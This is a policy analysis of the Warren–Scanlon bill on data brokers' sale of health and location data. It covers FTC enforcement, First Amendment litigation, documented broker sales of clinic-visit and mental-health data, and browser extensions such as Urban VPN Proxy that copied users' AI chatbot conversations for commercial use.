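The FTC's budget request lists two commissioners, Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans. The law provides for five, with no more than three from one party. According to Techdirt, President Trump fired the two Democrats in 2025, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026 that he had the power to do so. The third Republican could be Chris Mufarrige, who runs the agency's consumer protection work and whose Senate hearing was due on December 1, according to *Trump’s latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing* (Godoy, 2026). A president who disliked the bill's rules could now remove commissioners who wanted to enforce them.

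The current FTC has shown some interest in data brokers. In February 2026 it sent warnings to 13 of them, but under the law on foreign adversaries, which covers only a small part of their business. Its outline of consumer protection work for 2027 focuses on children's safety online, intimate images posted without consent, and robocalls and other scams, and does not mention brokers.

The FTC's approach to "surveillance pricing", the use of personal data to set individual prices, is another indication of how it might enforce the bill. Dayen (2026), in *FTC Says It Will Enforce Surveillance Pricing. It Won't*, criticizes the agency's policy statement for addressing only whether companies disclose the practice, without calling it unfair or deceptive. In October the FTC (2026) ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to provide information about surveillance pricing.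 An agency that favors disclosure might read a ban on sales narrowly, although the bill would not let it decide whether to have a ban.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), but the bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Democrats could question the FTC's leaders in hearings and influence its budget. But Trump would still choose the commissioners until January 2029, so state attorneys general and private plaintiffs might do much of the enforcing in the first years.

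### Sorrell v. IMS Health

Defendants in any of these lawsuits would probably argue that the bill violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The argument relies mainly on *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011), a U.S. Supreme Court case about the sale of other health records.

When a patient fills a prescription, the pharmacy records the drug, the dose and the doctor. As Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Vermont Prescription Data Mining Law* explains, many pharmacies removed the patients' identities and sold the rest to companies such as IMS Health. Drug makers bought reports showing what each doctor prescribed, and their salespeople used the reports to plan visits. Vermont prohibited the sale and use of these records for marketing unless the doctor consented, but researchers and others could still obtain them.

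The Court struck the law down by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech," according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011)*. The law failed because it singled out one kind of speech, marketing, and one kind of speaker, drug makers. Vermont said it was protecting doctors' privacy. Kennedy accepted that doctors might have an interest in keeping their prescribing confidential. But because the law left the records open to so many other users, he found that it was "not drawn to serve that interest," as the law firm blog Inside Privacy quotes him.

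Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, joined by Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan. He saw the law as ordinary business regulation that only indirectly affected what salespeople could say. He warned that if courts applied demanding free-speech tests to such laws, companies could challenge many routine regulations.

A data broker challenging the Warren–Scanlon bill would point out that the bill, too, restricts information because of its subject and imposes a special burden on one industry. The 2026 definition of a broker strengthens this argument because it would let a chatbot company sell a prompt directly to a life insurer but stop a broker from doing the same. The broker would question whether such a law is serious about privacy. The 2024 text would have stopped both sales, which would have weakened the broker's objection.

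Still, the bill differs from Vermont's law in ways that should help it. It forbids brokers to sell health data for any purpose, so it does not single out marketing or any other message. It also protects patients themselves, whereas the Vermont records identified only their doctors. Kennedy wrote that a law allowing sales in only a few narrow, well-justified circumstances would be a different case, citing HIPAA as an example. The bill's short list of exceptions fits that description fairly well, although the bill does not restrict direct sales. Congress can also defend targeting brokers on the ground that people have no dealings with them and little chance to refuse.

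Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends. EPIC's *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) argues that the Court treated the prescription records as a tool for making speech, like ink, which is not itself speech even though a state may not ration it to silence a view it dislikes. On this reading, a limit on selling data raises a First Amendment problem only when the government uses it against a particular viewpoint. EPIC's reading is a little too convenient, because Kennedy's sentence about creating and disseminating information is broader. But the broad reading might mean that HIPAA's limits on using patient records for marketing also violate free speech, a possibility Cohen raised in the *Wake Forest Law Review* and one few people would welcome.

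### Rulings on later privacy laws

The outcome of a free-speech challenge would depend largely on how strictly a court examines the law. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Intermediate scrutiny requires only a substantial interest and a reasonable fit between the law and that interest. EPIC finds that courts overwhelmingly apply intermediate scrutiny to limits on sharing personal information, particularly in business. It cites rulings that upheld laws on credit reports and viewing records.

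In *Trans Union v. FTC* (2001), the D.C. Circuit let the FTC forbid a credit bureau to sell marketing lists drawn from people's credit files. It reasoned that such lists concern private matters and so receive less protection than public debate. The same court would hear every appeal under the bill, which favors the bill's defenders. However, the decision is ten years older than *Sorrell*, and brokers would argue that the Supreme Court has since undermined it.

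The latest rulings, on versions of Daniel's Law, are less encouraging. These laws restrict disclosure of the home addresses and phone numbers of judges, police officers and other officials. New Jersey and other states passed them after a lawyer used people-search sites to find a federal judge's home and killed her son there in 2020.

On October 27, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit struck down West Virginia's version of Daniel's Law. In *Court strikes down West Virginia law*, Smalley (2026) calls the ruling a significant win for data brokers. The judges held that the law restricted speech because of its content and made brokers liable in too many circumstances. The trial judge had applied strict scrutiny. *West Virginia’s Daniel’s Law Held Facially Unconstitutional* (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025) explains his objection that officials could win damages without first asking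 a company to take the information down or showing that the company knew or should have known it was doing anything wrong.

New Jersey's law does require a request first. A federal trial court upheld it, and in April 2026 a court in New Jersey upheld it as applied to fundraising firms, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel’s Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026). In August, however, the state's Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs can recover actual damages without proving anything about the defendant's mental state, according to the law firm Klein Moynihan Turco. First Amendment experts quoted in Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say* thought the ruling probably meant the end of the law. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit was still considering the brokers' challenge in September, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses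 To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal*.

The Warren–Scanlon bill would let a plaintiff win damages without making a prior request or showing that the company knew of any wrongdoing, the same weakness that troubled the West Virginia judge. Requiring a prior request would make little sense for secret sales, but Congress could easily add a knowledge requirement by limiting damages and penalties to companies that knew, or should have known, what they were selling and to whom. Judges could still order other companies to stop selling the data.

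In other respects the bill is easier to defend. Home addresses often appear in public records, and the free-speech group FIRE objects on its case page, *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC*, that New Jersey's law bars publishing even addresses that anyone can look up. What a person types into a chatbot is normally private, and the bill's definition of a broker excludes companies to the extent that they pass on information that is already public. The bill also has an exemption for news reporting, which West Virginia's law lacked according to the press-freedom group RCFP's *Jackson v. Thomson Reuters America Corporation* (2026).

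Ciolli (2026), in the *North Carolina Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that courts are wrong to apply First Amendment scrutiny to laws like Daniel's Law. That may be right in principle, but drafters in Congress have to plan for judges who disagree. The bill would probably survive intermediate scrutiny but could well fail under strict scrutiny.

### Fraud checks, research and the cost of lawsuits

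Law360's *Atlas Data Privacy Corp, et al v. We Inform, LLC, et al* lists two trade groups among the organizations involved in the Third Circuit case. They are the Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents credit bureaus and background-check companies, and the Software & Information Industry Association. The industry also has practical objections to bans on selling data.

One objection to the bill is that banks and shops buy data to catch fraud. A bank may want to know whether a customer's phone is in Ohio while someone uses her card in Texas. The bill would stop a broker from selling the bank that location without her valid authorization, which a thief using her name is unlikely to help obtain. But the bank could still get the location from its own app, and almost no fraud check needs to know what she asked a chatbot about her health. Brokers' files also help criminals. A congressional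 investigation estimated that breaches at data brokers had cost consumers $20 billion in identity theft, according to The Markup's *Following Markup investigation, Congress finds data brokers cost consumers tens of billions* (2026). The fraud argument justifies little more than a narrow exception for location data.

Medical researchers also buy data, and the bill would let them keep buying patient records that a HIPAA-covered broker had stripped of identifying details, as well as statistics that nobody can link to a person or household. They would lose access to brokers' detailed records of people's movements or searches unless each person signed an authorization. Congress could exempt research, but *Sorrell* makes exemptions risky, because Vermont's willingness to let researchers use the records in that case helped persuade the Court that the state was not really protecting privacy. It would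 be safer to keep exemptions few and attach strict conditions to them, as HIPAA does.

Businesses also fear the cost of private suits. Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* reports that in October 2026 several Supreme Court justices worried that a broad reading of a federal law on video-viewing records would invite a flood of lawsuits. That law lets plaintiffs claim at least $2,500 each without proving a loss, so a class action with a million members could seek $2.5 billion. The Warren–Scanlon bill has no such minimum, which gives lawyers less reason to sue over trivial violations. Plaintiffs could still seek punitive damages and legal fees, and even a company that wins may spend heavily on its defense. But if Congress removed private suits from the bill, people whose data a broker had sold would depend on the FTC or their state attorney general.

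## Data brokers' sale of clinic visits and mental-health lists

Warren introduced the first version of the bill in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. She was worried about brokers selling phone location data, including records of visits to abortion clinics. Brokers were also selling lists of people with depression. Journalists, researchers and the FTC have since documented these sales in enough detail to show which ones the bill would stop.

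### From a phone app to a buyer

When a woman lets a free weather app see her location, a broker can collect it directly through its own code inside the app. The app may also share her location when it sells advertising space. It sends a description of the phone, often with its location, to an online exchange, which passes the description to many companies. They bid for the space in a fraction of a second, and all of them receive the data, including those that lose. Geoghegan and Winters write in *A Health Privacy 'Check-Up'* that data from these auctions, known as real-time bidding, can also reach brokers.

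The record usually carries an advertising ID instead of the phone owner's name. This ID is a code that the phone's software assigns for marketing. The data is therefore pseudonymous, but the phone's movements can still identify its owner. If a phone spends every night at one house and every weekday at one office, a buyer could probably find the owner in property records. Some brokers will match the phone to a person for a fee. *Understanding Data Brokers* (2026), a paper from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, lists "identity resolution" among the industry's services.

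Health websites leak data through tracking pixels, bits of code that send another company data about who has visited a page. According to Geoghegan and Winters, a third of top hospitals' websites had Meta's pixel. A broker can combine page visits with shopping records and public files, then sort people into groups such as "diabetes" or "likelihood of having anxiety." Some of this sorting is guesswork. Geoghegan and Winters cite a 2018 ProPublica report that brokers might treat buying plus-size clothing as a sign of depression risk.

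Data brokers sell to advertisers, insurers, public health researchers, and banks trying to detect fraud. Stanford HAI's *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that 32 brokers on California's registry sell data to generative AI developers, who don't have to disclose in detail how they use it.

### A week of clinic visits for $160

Vice's *Data Broker Is Selling Location Data of People Who Visit Abortion Clinics* appeared on May 3, 2022, the day after Politico published a leaked draft of the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. Vice had paid just over $160 for a week of data on more than 600 Planned Parenthood sites, some of which provide abortions. The seller, SafeGraph, gathered locations from phone apps. Its data showed where groups of visitors came from, how long they stayed and where they went next.

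SafeGraph's product grouped visitors by the census tract where they lived, an area that typically has about 4,000 residents, and did not list individual women. In a statement that NECN quoted, the company said it sold data only about "physical places (not individuals)" and knew of no malicious use. Zach Edwards, a cybersecurity researcher, called it "bonkers dangerous" to let people buy data on which tracts a clinic's visitors came from. The risk depends largely on how many visitors came from a tract. Nine visitors from a Chicago tract could be almost anyone, but neighbors might easily identify a single visitor from a tract in rural Texas.

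Within days, SafeGraph removed data on family planning centers from its online shop, though no federal law required it to. Similar data remained easy to find. Human Rights Watch's *How Data Targets People Seeking Abortion* (2022) described such location data as widely available on the open market, including to political candidates.

Some buyers wanted to reach individual women. *Wyden, Warren, Sanders, Whitehouse Renew Push to Protect Americans' Sensitive Data*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office (2024), quotes him as saying that far-right activists had paid brokers to target clinic visitors' devices with misinformation about their choices. To do this, a broker needs to know which phones were at the clinic, so a count of visitors is not enough.

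### Names and addresses of people with depression

The best evidence on health lists comes from a Duke University study, *Data Brokers and the Sale of Americans' Mental Health Data* (Kim, 2023). In the fall of 2021, Kim spent two months asking companies about buying such data. She found 34 companies through searches such as "mental health data for sale" and reached three more by referral. She said she was a researcher with a $2,500 budget and asked for data on people with depression or anxiety, including the antidepressants they took.

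Of the 37 companies, 26 replied, eight of them only with automatic messages. Eleven were willing to sell. Kim could not name the companies because of confidentiality terms. The one she calls data broker 4 offered the names and postal addresses of people with depression, bipolar disorder, panic disorder and PTSD, and directed her to a list titled "Anxiety Sufferers." Others offered records without names, and several never made clear whether their records included names.

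Some of the prices were low enough for a small business or a stalker to afford. One company charged $275 per 1,000 records with a minimum order of 5,000, or $1,375, although the study's summary gives $275 as the price of all 5,000. Another charged 20 cents a record for 10,000 records and 6 cents a record for 435,780 (about $26,000). The highest price was $75,000 to $100,000 for a year's access.

The ten companies that stayed in contact all asked what the data was for, but Kim saw almost no sign that they checked her answer. Data broker 4 asked to see the letter she would send to the people on its list. It rejected a draft that mentioned depression and anxiety, so she wrote a vaguer one. As far as she could tell, a buyer could still have sent the first letter.

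HIPAA made a difference where it applied. One company told Kim that it had identifiable patient data but that the law allowed it to offer her only aggregated figures. Another said its data was easier to use because HIPAA did not protect it.

Kim adapted the study from her undergraduate thesis, and the companies in it were not a random sample. She also had to rely on what salespeople told her, and they may have exaggerated. One claimed that its predictions of people's ailments were 77 to 85 percent accurate. Even if that is true, the company was linking many people to the wrong illness.

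### Broken promises at GoodRx and BetterHelp

No general federal law prohibited these sales, and none does now. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule under the Fair Credit Reporting Act to limit brokers' sales of sensitive information. The Trump administration withdrew the proposal in May 2025, according to *Opt-Out Obstacles* (2026), a report by the Democratic minority of Congress's Joint Economic Committee. The FTC has relied mainly on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive and unfair business practices.

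GoodRx deceived users in the simplest way, by breaking a promise. It shared their data with Facebook and Google for years, and the advertising company Criteo received data too. The FTC alleged that in August 2019 GoodRx compiled lists of people who had bought particular drugs, including heart and blood-pressure medicines. It uploaded their email addresses and phone numbers to Facebook to find their profiles and show them health ads. Its telehealth site also displayed a seal falsely suggesting that it complied with HIPAA.

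The $1.5 million penalty was for GoodRx's failure to tell users about the disclosures, which broke the FTC's breach notification rule. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 itself. More than 55 million people had visited or used GoodRx's site or apps since 2017, so the penalty came to less than three cents per person. The order's other terms, which probably matter more, permanently forbid GoodRx to share users' health information for advertising, require express consent for other sharing, and make the company tell the recipients to delete what it sent them.

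BetterHelp, an online therapy service, settled a similar case the same year. The FTC alleged that it had promised to keep users' health information private, then shared their email addresses and information from its intake questionnaire with Facebook, Snapchat and other companies. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million for refunds and to stop sharing health data for advertising.

### Unfair sales at Kochava and Gravy Analytics

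Most people have never heard of the brokers that hold their data, so those brokers have made them no promises. The FTC has argued that the brokers' sale of the data is itself unfair, rather than that it breaks a promise. The agency must show that the sale causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it.

In August 2022 the FTC used this argument against Kochava, an Idaho broker that sold location data from hundreds of millions of mobile devices. The data could reveal visits to reproductive health clinics, addiction recovery centers and domestic violence shelters. A federal judge dismissed the first complaint but let the FTC amend it, and in February 2024 he allowed the case to proceed. He ruled that an invasion of privacy can itself be a substantial injury, and that the FTC did not have to show that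 Kochava's own data had already harmed someone, because harm from similar data made injury likely. *FTC's Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*, a Notice & Comment article by three former federal officials, recommends the approach to state regulators.

The case ended in a settlement, so no appeals court reviewed that reasoning. The FTC filed the agreed order on May 4, 2026, after both of its commissioners approved it, according to PPC Land's *FTC closes Kochava location data case with strict consent rules* (2026). The law firm Willkie (2026) notes that Kochava neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

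Kochava and the subsidiary that took over its broker business may now sell data on a consumer's visits to sensitive places only if the consumer has a direct relationship with them, expressly consents, and has asked for the service that uses the data. This amounts to a ban for a company that never deals with consumers. But the restriction covers only certain places, such as medical facilities, religious organizations and shelters, and a stalker could learn just as much from a week of a woman's trips between her home, her office and a coffee shop.

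*Notice & Comment* also finds the Kochava order weaker than the one the FTC obtained against the broker X-Mode in 2024. Kochava may still use sensitive location data itself, for instance to decide which ads someone sees, and the order does not expressly forbid the company from keeping data indefinitely. Its list of sensitive places adds military sites but omits union offices and prisons, which X-Mode's order included.

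The FTC brought a similar case against Gravy Analytics in December 2024. It alleged that the broker drew virtual boundaries around places and events to list the people who went there, including visitors to "breast cancer-related events." The final order, issued in January 2025, bars Gravy and its subsidiary Venntel from selling or using sensitive location data, with exceptions for national security and law enforcement. That month, hackers leaked location records from Gravy's systems.

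Each of these orders binds only the companies it names, and the one against Kochava took nearly four years. Federal prosecutors can act when a broker knows that its customers are criminals, but it is much harder to charge a broker that never asks who is buying. The Joint Economic Committee Minority reports that in 2021 several brokers agreed to pay nearly $200 million to resolve charges that they had knowingly sold data on elderly and other vulnerable people to scammers.

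### Police and foreign militaries as buyers

The law enforcement exception in Gravy's order matters because Venntel sold location data to government agencies. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of a phone's movements from the phone company. Several agencies concluded that they didn't need a warrant for data sold on the open market. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that immigration authorities were using Venntel's data. In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that three of the department's agencies had not followed privacy rules when they bought such data. The House voted 219 to 199 in April 2024 to restrict these purchases, but the Senate never voted on the bill.

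Foreign governments may also be buying data from brokers. In May 2026, Senator Ron Wyden, the Republican representative Pat Harrigan and 12 other members of Congress released a statement from US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. The command had received "multiple threat reports" that adversaries were using commercial location data to target or surveil US personnel during its operation against Iran, according to *Foreign Adversaries Are Using Commercial Location Data to Target U.S. Servicemembers*, from Wyden's office.

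The members called this the first confirmation that adversaries were using commercial location data to target troops in an active war zone. The command was more guarded, referring to reports of a threat. According to Dawn's *Pentagon says US military personnel reportedly being targeted using location data*, the message gave no further details, so the public does not know which company supplied the data or whether any attack relied on it. Sherman (2026), in *Iran War Shows Adversaries Can Exploit Big Data, Too*, thinks the reports probably concern the coordinates and identifying codes of individual phones.

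The military had known of the danger for a decade. In 2016 a contractor reportedly showed special operations officials that it could track phones from their bases in the Middle East. *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on US Military Personnel* (Sherman et al., 2023) later presented a 12-month study of the trade, funded by the US Military Academy. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren says the study showed how easily brokers sold data on service members to web addresses in the United States and abroad. Yet in April 2026 the command said that phones the Defense Department issued still had their advertising IDs switched on.

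Federal law bars American brokers from selling this data to Iran. Iran could still collect it from advertising auctions or buy it through a front company, which a broker that does little vetting may never notice. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would bar brokers from knowingly selling or buying data on defense personnel and their families. The Warren–Scanlon bill would protect everyone's location data but would not ban buying it.

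### Where the $300 billion figure comes from

Warren's office gives no source for its claim that data brokerage is a $300 billion industry. In December 2024, the bill's sponsors put it at $200 billion. The new figure most likely comes from market research firms, several of which publish estimates close to it. IMARC Group's *Data Broker Market Size, Share, Trends and Forecast* (2026) gives $298.3 billion for 2025, and The Business Research Company's *Data Broker Global Market Report* gives $303.1 billion for 2024.

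KBV Research's *Data Broker Market* estimates the global market at $287.5 billion for 2025 and attributes about 40 percent of the previous year's revenue to North America. If that share held in 2025, the region would account for roughly $115 billion. Grand View Research's *Data Broker Market Size, Share & Trends Analysis Report* estimates the global market at $278 billion for 2024, but it counts business data as well as consumer data, so its total can include data that isn't about people.

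Other firms' estimates differ widely. Knowledge Sourcing Intelligence's *Data Broker Market expected to reach USD 616.541 billion by 2030* puts the 2025 market at $433.9 billion, while 360iResearch's *Data Broker Market by Data Type, Delivery Method, End User Industry* puts it at $247.8 million, less than a thousandth of that. Either 360iResearch defines the market very narrowly or "million" is a typo for "billion." None of these totals isolates American health and location data, so the $300 billion figure is a poor guide to what the bill would cost the industry.

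### The bill applied to these cases

The table assumes that nobody has signed a valid authorization, and it leaves out state law.

| Transfer | Federal law now | Warren–Scanlon bill |
|---|---|---|
| An app maker gives phone locations to a broker | Legal unless deceptive or unfair | Illegal, section 2(b) |
| Kochava sells data on phones' visits to clinics | Illegal under its 2026 order | Illegal, section 2(a) |
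| SafeGraph sells counts of clinic visitors | Generally legal | Probably legal |
| A broker sells names of people with depression | Generally legal | Illegal, section 2(a) |
| A broker sells phone locations to the police | Generally legal | Illegal, section 2(a) |
| BetterHelp gives users' health information to Facebook | Illegal if it breaks a promise | Legal unless Facebook is a broker |
| GoodRx uploads lists of drug buyers to Facebook | Illegal under its 2023 order | Unclear |

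The bill would most affect sales like Kochava's and those in Kim's study. The FTC would not have to prove a broken promise or a likely injury, and the ban would apply to every broker at once. It would cover location data showing visits to coffee shops as well as clinics, and inferred illnesses as well as diagnosed ones.

The bill might not cover the best-known sale, SafeGraph's to Vice. A count of visitors from a city tract would usually fall outside the bill's minimum definition of data, because nobody could link it to a particular person or household. If SafeGraph sold only such counts, it might not be a data broker under the bill, and apps could keep supplying it with locations. The FTC could close much of this gap by treating very small counts as linkable.

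Some health lists are compiled from information that people provide about themselves. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership cites Epsilon's consumer surveys and the warranty cards that Acxiom collects as examples. A company that sold only the answers to its own surveys would not be a broker under the 2026 definition, so it could sell an advertiser the names of everyone who ticked "depression." Epsilon and Acxiom also deal in purchase records from retailers, which would probably make them brokers and prohibit them from making such a sale.

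Section 2(b) would probably not cover GoodRx's uploads, because it is doubtful that Facebook is a broker, but GoodRx might have been one itself. According to the FTC, pharmacy benefit managers, the firms that process drug claims, told GoodRx when someone bought a medicine with one of its coupons. GoodRx had not collected that information directly from its users, and it may well have used it to compile the lists. If GoodRx was a broker, Section 2(a) would forbid the uploads whether or not Facebook was one. GoodRx would argue that Facebook gave it nothing of value for the lists, and that its own product was discounts rather than data, which could bring GoodRx within one of the bill's exclusions.

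BetterHelp would have an easier defense because its users filled in the questionnaire themselves. The bill might therefore not have prevented the conduct in either of the FTC's two best-known health privacy cases of 2023, and users' protection would still depend on whether the company had broken a promise.

The bill leaves a similar gap for government purchases. A police department could no longer buy a phone's location records from a broker, but it could still buy them from a weather app that collected them, because neither the app nor the department is a broker. HIPRA would limit such sales of health data, including location records that reveal treatment. The Petrie-Flom Center explains that a company could not give this data to a government agency without a warrant, a subpoena or similar legal process.

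## Browser extensions that copied chatbot conversations for sale

A company can get chatbot conversations without help from the chatbot's maker. A browser extension, a small program that adds a feature such as ad blocking to Chrome or Edge, can often read everything on a page, including both sides of a chat. In December 2025 the security firm Koi reported that extensions with about 8 million users had been copying chats since July. Their publisher was affiliated with a data broker.

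### The July 2025 update to Urban VPN Proxy

Koi used its own AI tool to search for extensions that could read chats and send them elsewhere. Urban VPN Proxy, a free Chrome extension with more than 6 million users, appeared near the top of the results, though Koi had expected to find obscure extensions. The extension had a "Featured" badge, which Google awards after a review. A VPN, or virtual private network, routes internet traffic through another company's server, and many people install one for privacy.

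The publisher, Urban Cyber Security, released version 5.5.0 on July 9, 2025. Koi found that this was the first version to copy chats. Chrome and Edge update extensions automatically, so existing users received the new code. When they opened ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or any of five other chatbots, the extension inserted a script into the page. The script took over the browser functions that send and receive data, so every prompt and reply passed through the extension's code. The extension then sent a copy to Urban's servers, with the time, a conversation ID and the name of the AI model.

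The copying continued when users disconnected the VPN or turned off "AI protection," a feature that warned them before they gave a chatbot an email address or phone number. They could stop it only by disabling or removing the extension.

Koi found the same code in 1ClickVPN Proxy, Urban Browser Guard and Urban Ad Blocker. All four products had Chrome and Edge versions, making eight extensions with just over 8 million users, according to the stores' counts. Antipov (2026), in *Бесплатный VPN с двойным дном*, a Russian news report, cautions that the number of installations differs from the number of victims. Some people who installed an extension may never have opened a chatbot, and others may have installed it in two browsers.

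Koi's analysis of the code is strong evidence of what left people's computers, but it cannot show what happened to the chats on Urban's servers. Koi relied on Urban's privacy policy for that. The policy said that Urban disclosed prompts "for marketing analytics purposes" and shared browsing data, including prompts and replies, with its affiliate BiScience. BiScience used the raw data to produce "insights" for business partners. The policy therefore confirms that Urban used the chats commercially, but, as Antipov notes, the public still doesn't know how much Urban passed on or on what terms.

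BiScience owns Urban, according to The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025). Other researchers had already found that BiScience was collecting the browsing histories of millions of people and linking them to permanent device identifiers.

### The store listing and the privacy policy

Urban declared on the extension's Chrome store page that it did not sell user data to third parties "outside of the approved use cases." The page listed web history and website content among the data the extension handled, but not AI chats. Urban disclosed the collection of prompts and replies in a 6,000-word privacy policy (Goodin, 2025, *Browser extensions with 8 million users collect extended AI conversations*).

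New users also saw a consent prompt during setup. It listed "ChatAI communication" among the data the extension processed and said the purpose was to provide "these protections." Koi found that users who had installed the extension before July 2025 never saw the updated prompt. Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) describes the collection as "technically disclosed" but so far outside users' expectations that most would never knowingly agree to it.

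Urban could argue that its sales were among the approved use cases, but Google's rules prohibit extension makers from transferring user data to data brokers, and marketing analytics has little to do with running a VPN. In January 2025 an anonymous researcher quoted by The Hacker News accused BiScience and its partners of exploiting the exceptions for approved uses by adding features that supposedly needed people's browsing history. The FTC could treat the contradiction between the listing and the policy as deception, the theory it used against GoodRx.

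### Removal, return and a lawsuit

Google took the "Featured" badge off the extensions within days of Koi's report. All four had disappeared from the Chrome store by December 18 and from Microsoft's by December 23. Koi could not tell whether Google had removed them or Urban had withdrawn them. Microsoft told The Hacker News that it was investigating, while Google did not immediately reply. Urban did not answer Goodin's questions, but according to Antipov, it later published a response denying that it had collected chats secretly.

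Urban VPN Proxy was back within a month. The Chrome Web Store's *Urban VPN Proxy* page lists a version dated January 12, 2026. The new description mentions web addresses, ad clicks and other browsing data, but not chats. *Urban VPN Review* (Gray, 2026) puts the extension's users at 7 million, more than before Koi's report. Gray also found that Urban's policy describes its parent company as a data broker and lists chatbot prompts and replies among the data shared with business customers in aggregated form. Gray's November tests covered the VPN's speed and security, so they don't show whether the extension still copies chats.

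In spring 2026, Tom's Guide's *Urban VPN has released its own in-house protocol* reported that Urban's website had an opt-out page for users who wanted the company to stop "selling your data anonymously to 3rd parties." Users would have to know about the sales to look for the page.

On December 3, 2026, the federal court for Northern California registered a proposed class action, *Rapoport v. Urban Cyber Security*. Antipov reports that the plaintiff, a California resident, alleges that Urban profited from intercepted chats. If the case gets far enough for the two sides to exchange evidence, Urban may have to reveal what it gave BiScience.

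A group of ad blockers known as PromptSnatcher also took conversations from 90,000 users, according to Daily Security Review's *PromptSnatcher Extensions Stole AI Chats From 90,000 Users*. The extensions did block ads, so users had little reason to suspect them. Some companies are more open about the practice. The security blog HackingPassion quotes terms that the web analytics company Similarweb adopted in January 2026, which cover the prompts people submit to AI tools and their "uploaded files", which could include lab reports.

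### 205 searches of a marketing database

Lee S. Dryburgh, a consultant on how companies appear in chatbots' answers, investigated what a customer could buy. He searched a platform used for "generative engine optimization," the business of getting a brand mentioned in those answers. His 205 searches returned about 490 different prompts from at least 435 people, according to SC Media's *Expert flags misuse of AI chatbot messages*. The prompts fell into 20 sensitive categories, including mental health, medical diagnoses and immigration status. The Daily Perspective's *Your AI Confessions Are Being Sold. Here's How* (2026) covered his findings in early March, after he had shared them with the technology news site The Register.

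The platform identified people by codes but stored their words in full. Briefly's *Chatbot data harvesting yields sensitive personal info* quotes Dryburgh as saying that many prompts contained real names, dates of birth, medical record numbers and diagnosis codes. He was most alarmed to find that health workers had pasted in real patients' data. Some of those patients may never have used a chatbot.

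Dryburgh's test is good evidence that the platform's customers could find and read strangers' health questions. It doesn't show how common such prompts are, because he searched for sensitive subjects instead of drawing a random sample. It also doesn't identify the extensions that captured the chats. The test is hard to repeat because SC Media does not name the platform, and Dryburgh also sells advice in the same market. His account is still plausible, since Koi had already shown that extensions could capture full conversations, and Urban's policy described a commercial use for them.

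### Profound and the "opt-in" defense

In 2025 Dryburgh had made a similar accusation against a named company, Profound, which tells businesses how they appear in chatbots' answers. He said it was getting people's conversations through browser extensions. The blog Mr Branding (2025), summarizing a PCMag article, reported that Profound had been licensing the data to corporate clients for months. Some of the stored questions were about people's health, money and relationships, although Profound may have anonymized the questions.

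Profound denied using stolen data. A spokesperson said its data was "100 percent opt-in by the end-user" and complied with European and California privacy law, according to Briefly's *Your AI conversations are a new treasure trove for marketers*. Briefly also quotes a sales email from an unnamed sender that offered access to more than 150 million conversations from users who had "opted in to be tracked."

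Dryburgh and Profound could both be describing the same data accurately, because someone who clicks through a prompt like Urban's has formally opted in but may not know that a marketing firm will receive her questions. The published accounts show that companies sell access to real conversations, but they do not trace any one person's chat from her browser to a Profound customer.

### Why replacing a name with a code is not enough

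The platform that Dryburgh searched used SHA-256, a standard formula that turns an identifier into a string of 64 characters. The same identifier always produces the same string, and nobody has a practical way to reverse the formula. But if a company applies it to email addresses, anyone with a list of addresses can run each one through the formula and look for matches.

The larger problem is that the code replaces only the identifier attached to the chat. If a user pastes in a discharge letter with her name at the top, her name remains in the text. Urban said it used filters to remove names, but admitted that it could not "fully guarantee the removal of all sensitive or personal information."

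Even a filter that removed every name would leave details that could identify someone. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot her due date and that she lives in a town of 34,000 people. About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year, or roughly 10,000 a day, and the town has about one ten-thousandth of the country's population. So on average, only about one woman there would have that due date, and a neighbor or an employer could probably work out who she was.

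A buyer could identify a user from details spread across several conversations if the company uses the same code for all her chats. The buyer could put her pregnancy question next to a cover letter from March and a question about her daughter's school from June. Malwarebytes notes that people have given chatbots their full résumés, which usually include a name, an employer and a phone number. A buyer could use one résumé to identify who wrote every other chat filed under the same code.

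A broker may also be able to identify who wrote a copied chat by matching it to a person's browsing history and device identifier from the same device. Chatbot websites create a similar risk through the trackers they embed. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) recorded what the web versions of 42 chatbots sent to other companies as a user typed and clicked. They found that 21 sent conversation titles to outside trackers and nine sent users' prompts word for word. Many also sent users' email addresses, which would let a tracker connect a conversation to a person.

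Under the Warren–Scanlon bill, "data" must include information that is "linked, or reasonably linkable," to specific people. A prompt containing its author's name clearly qualifies, even if the company labels it with a code. So should a set of chats that together reveal a due date, a town and an employer. A single question about drinking alcohol while taking metformin would not qualify by itself, but it might if the same code linked it to the user's résumé.

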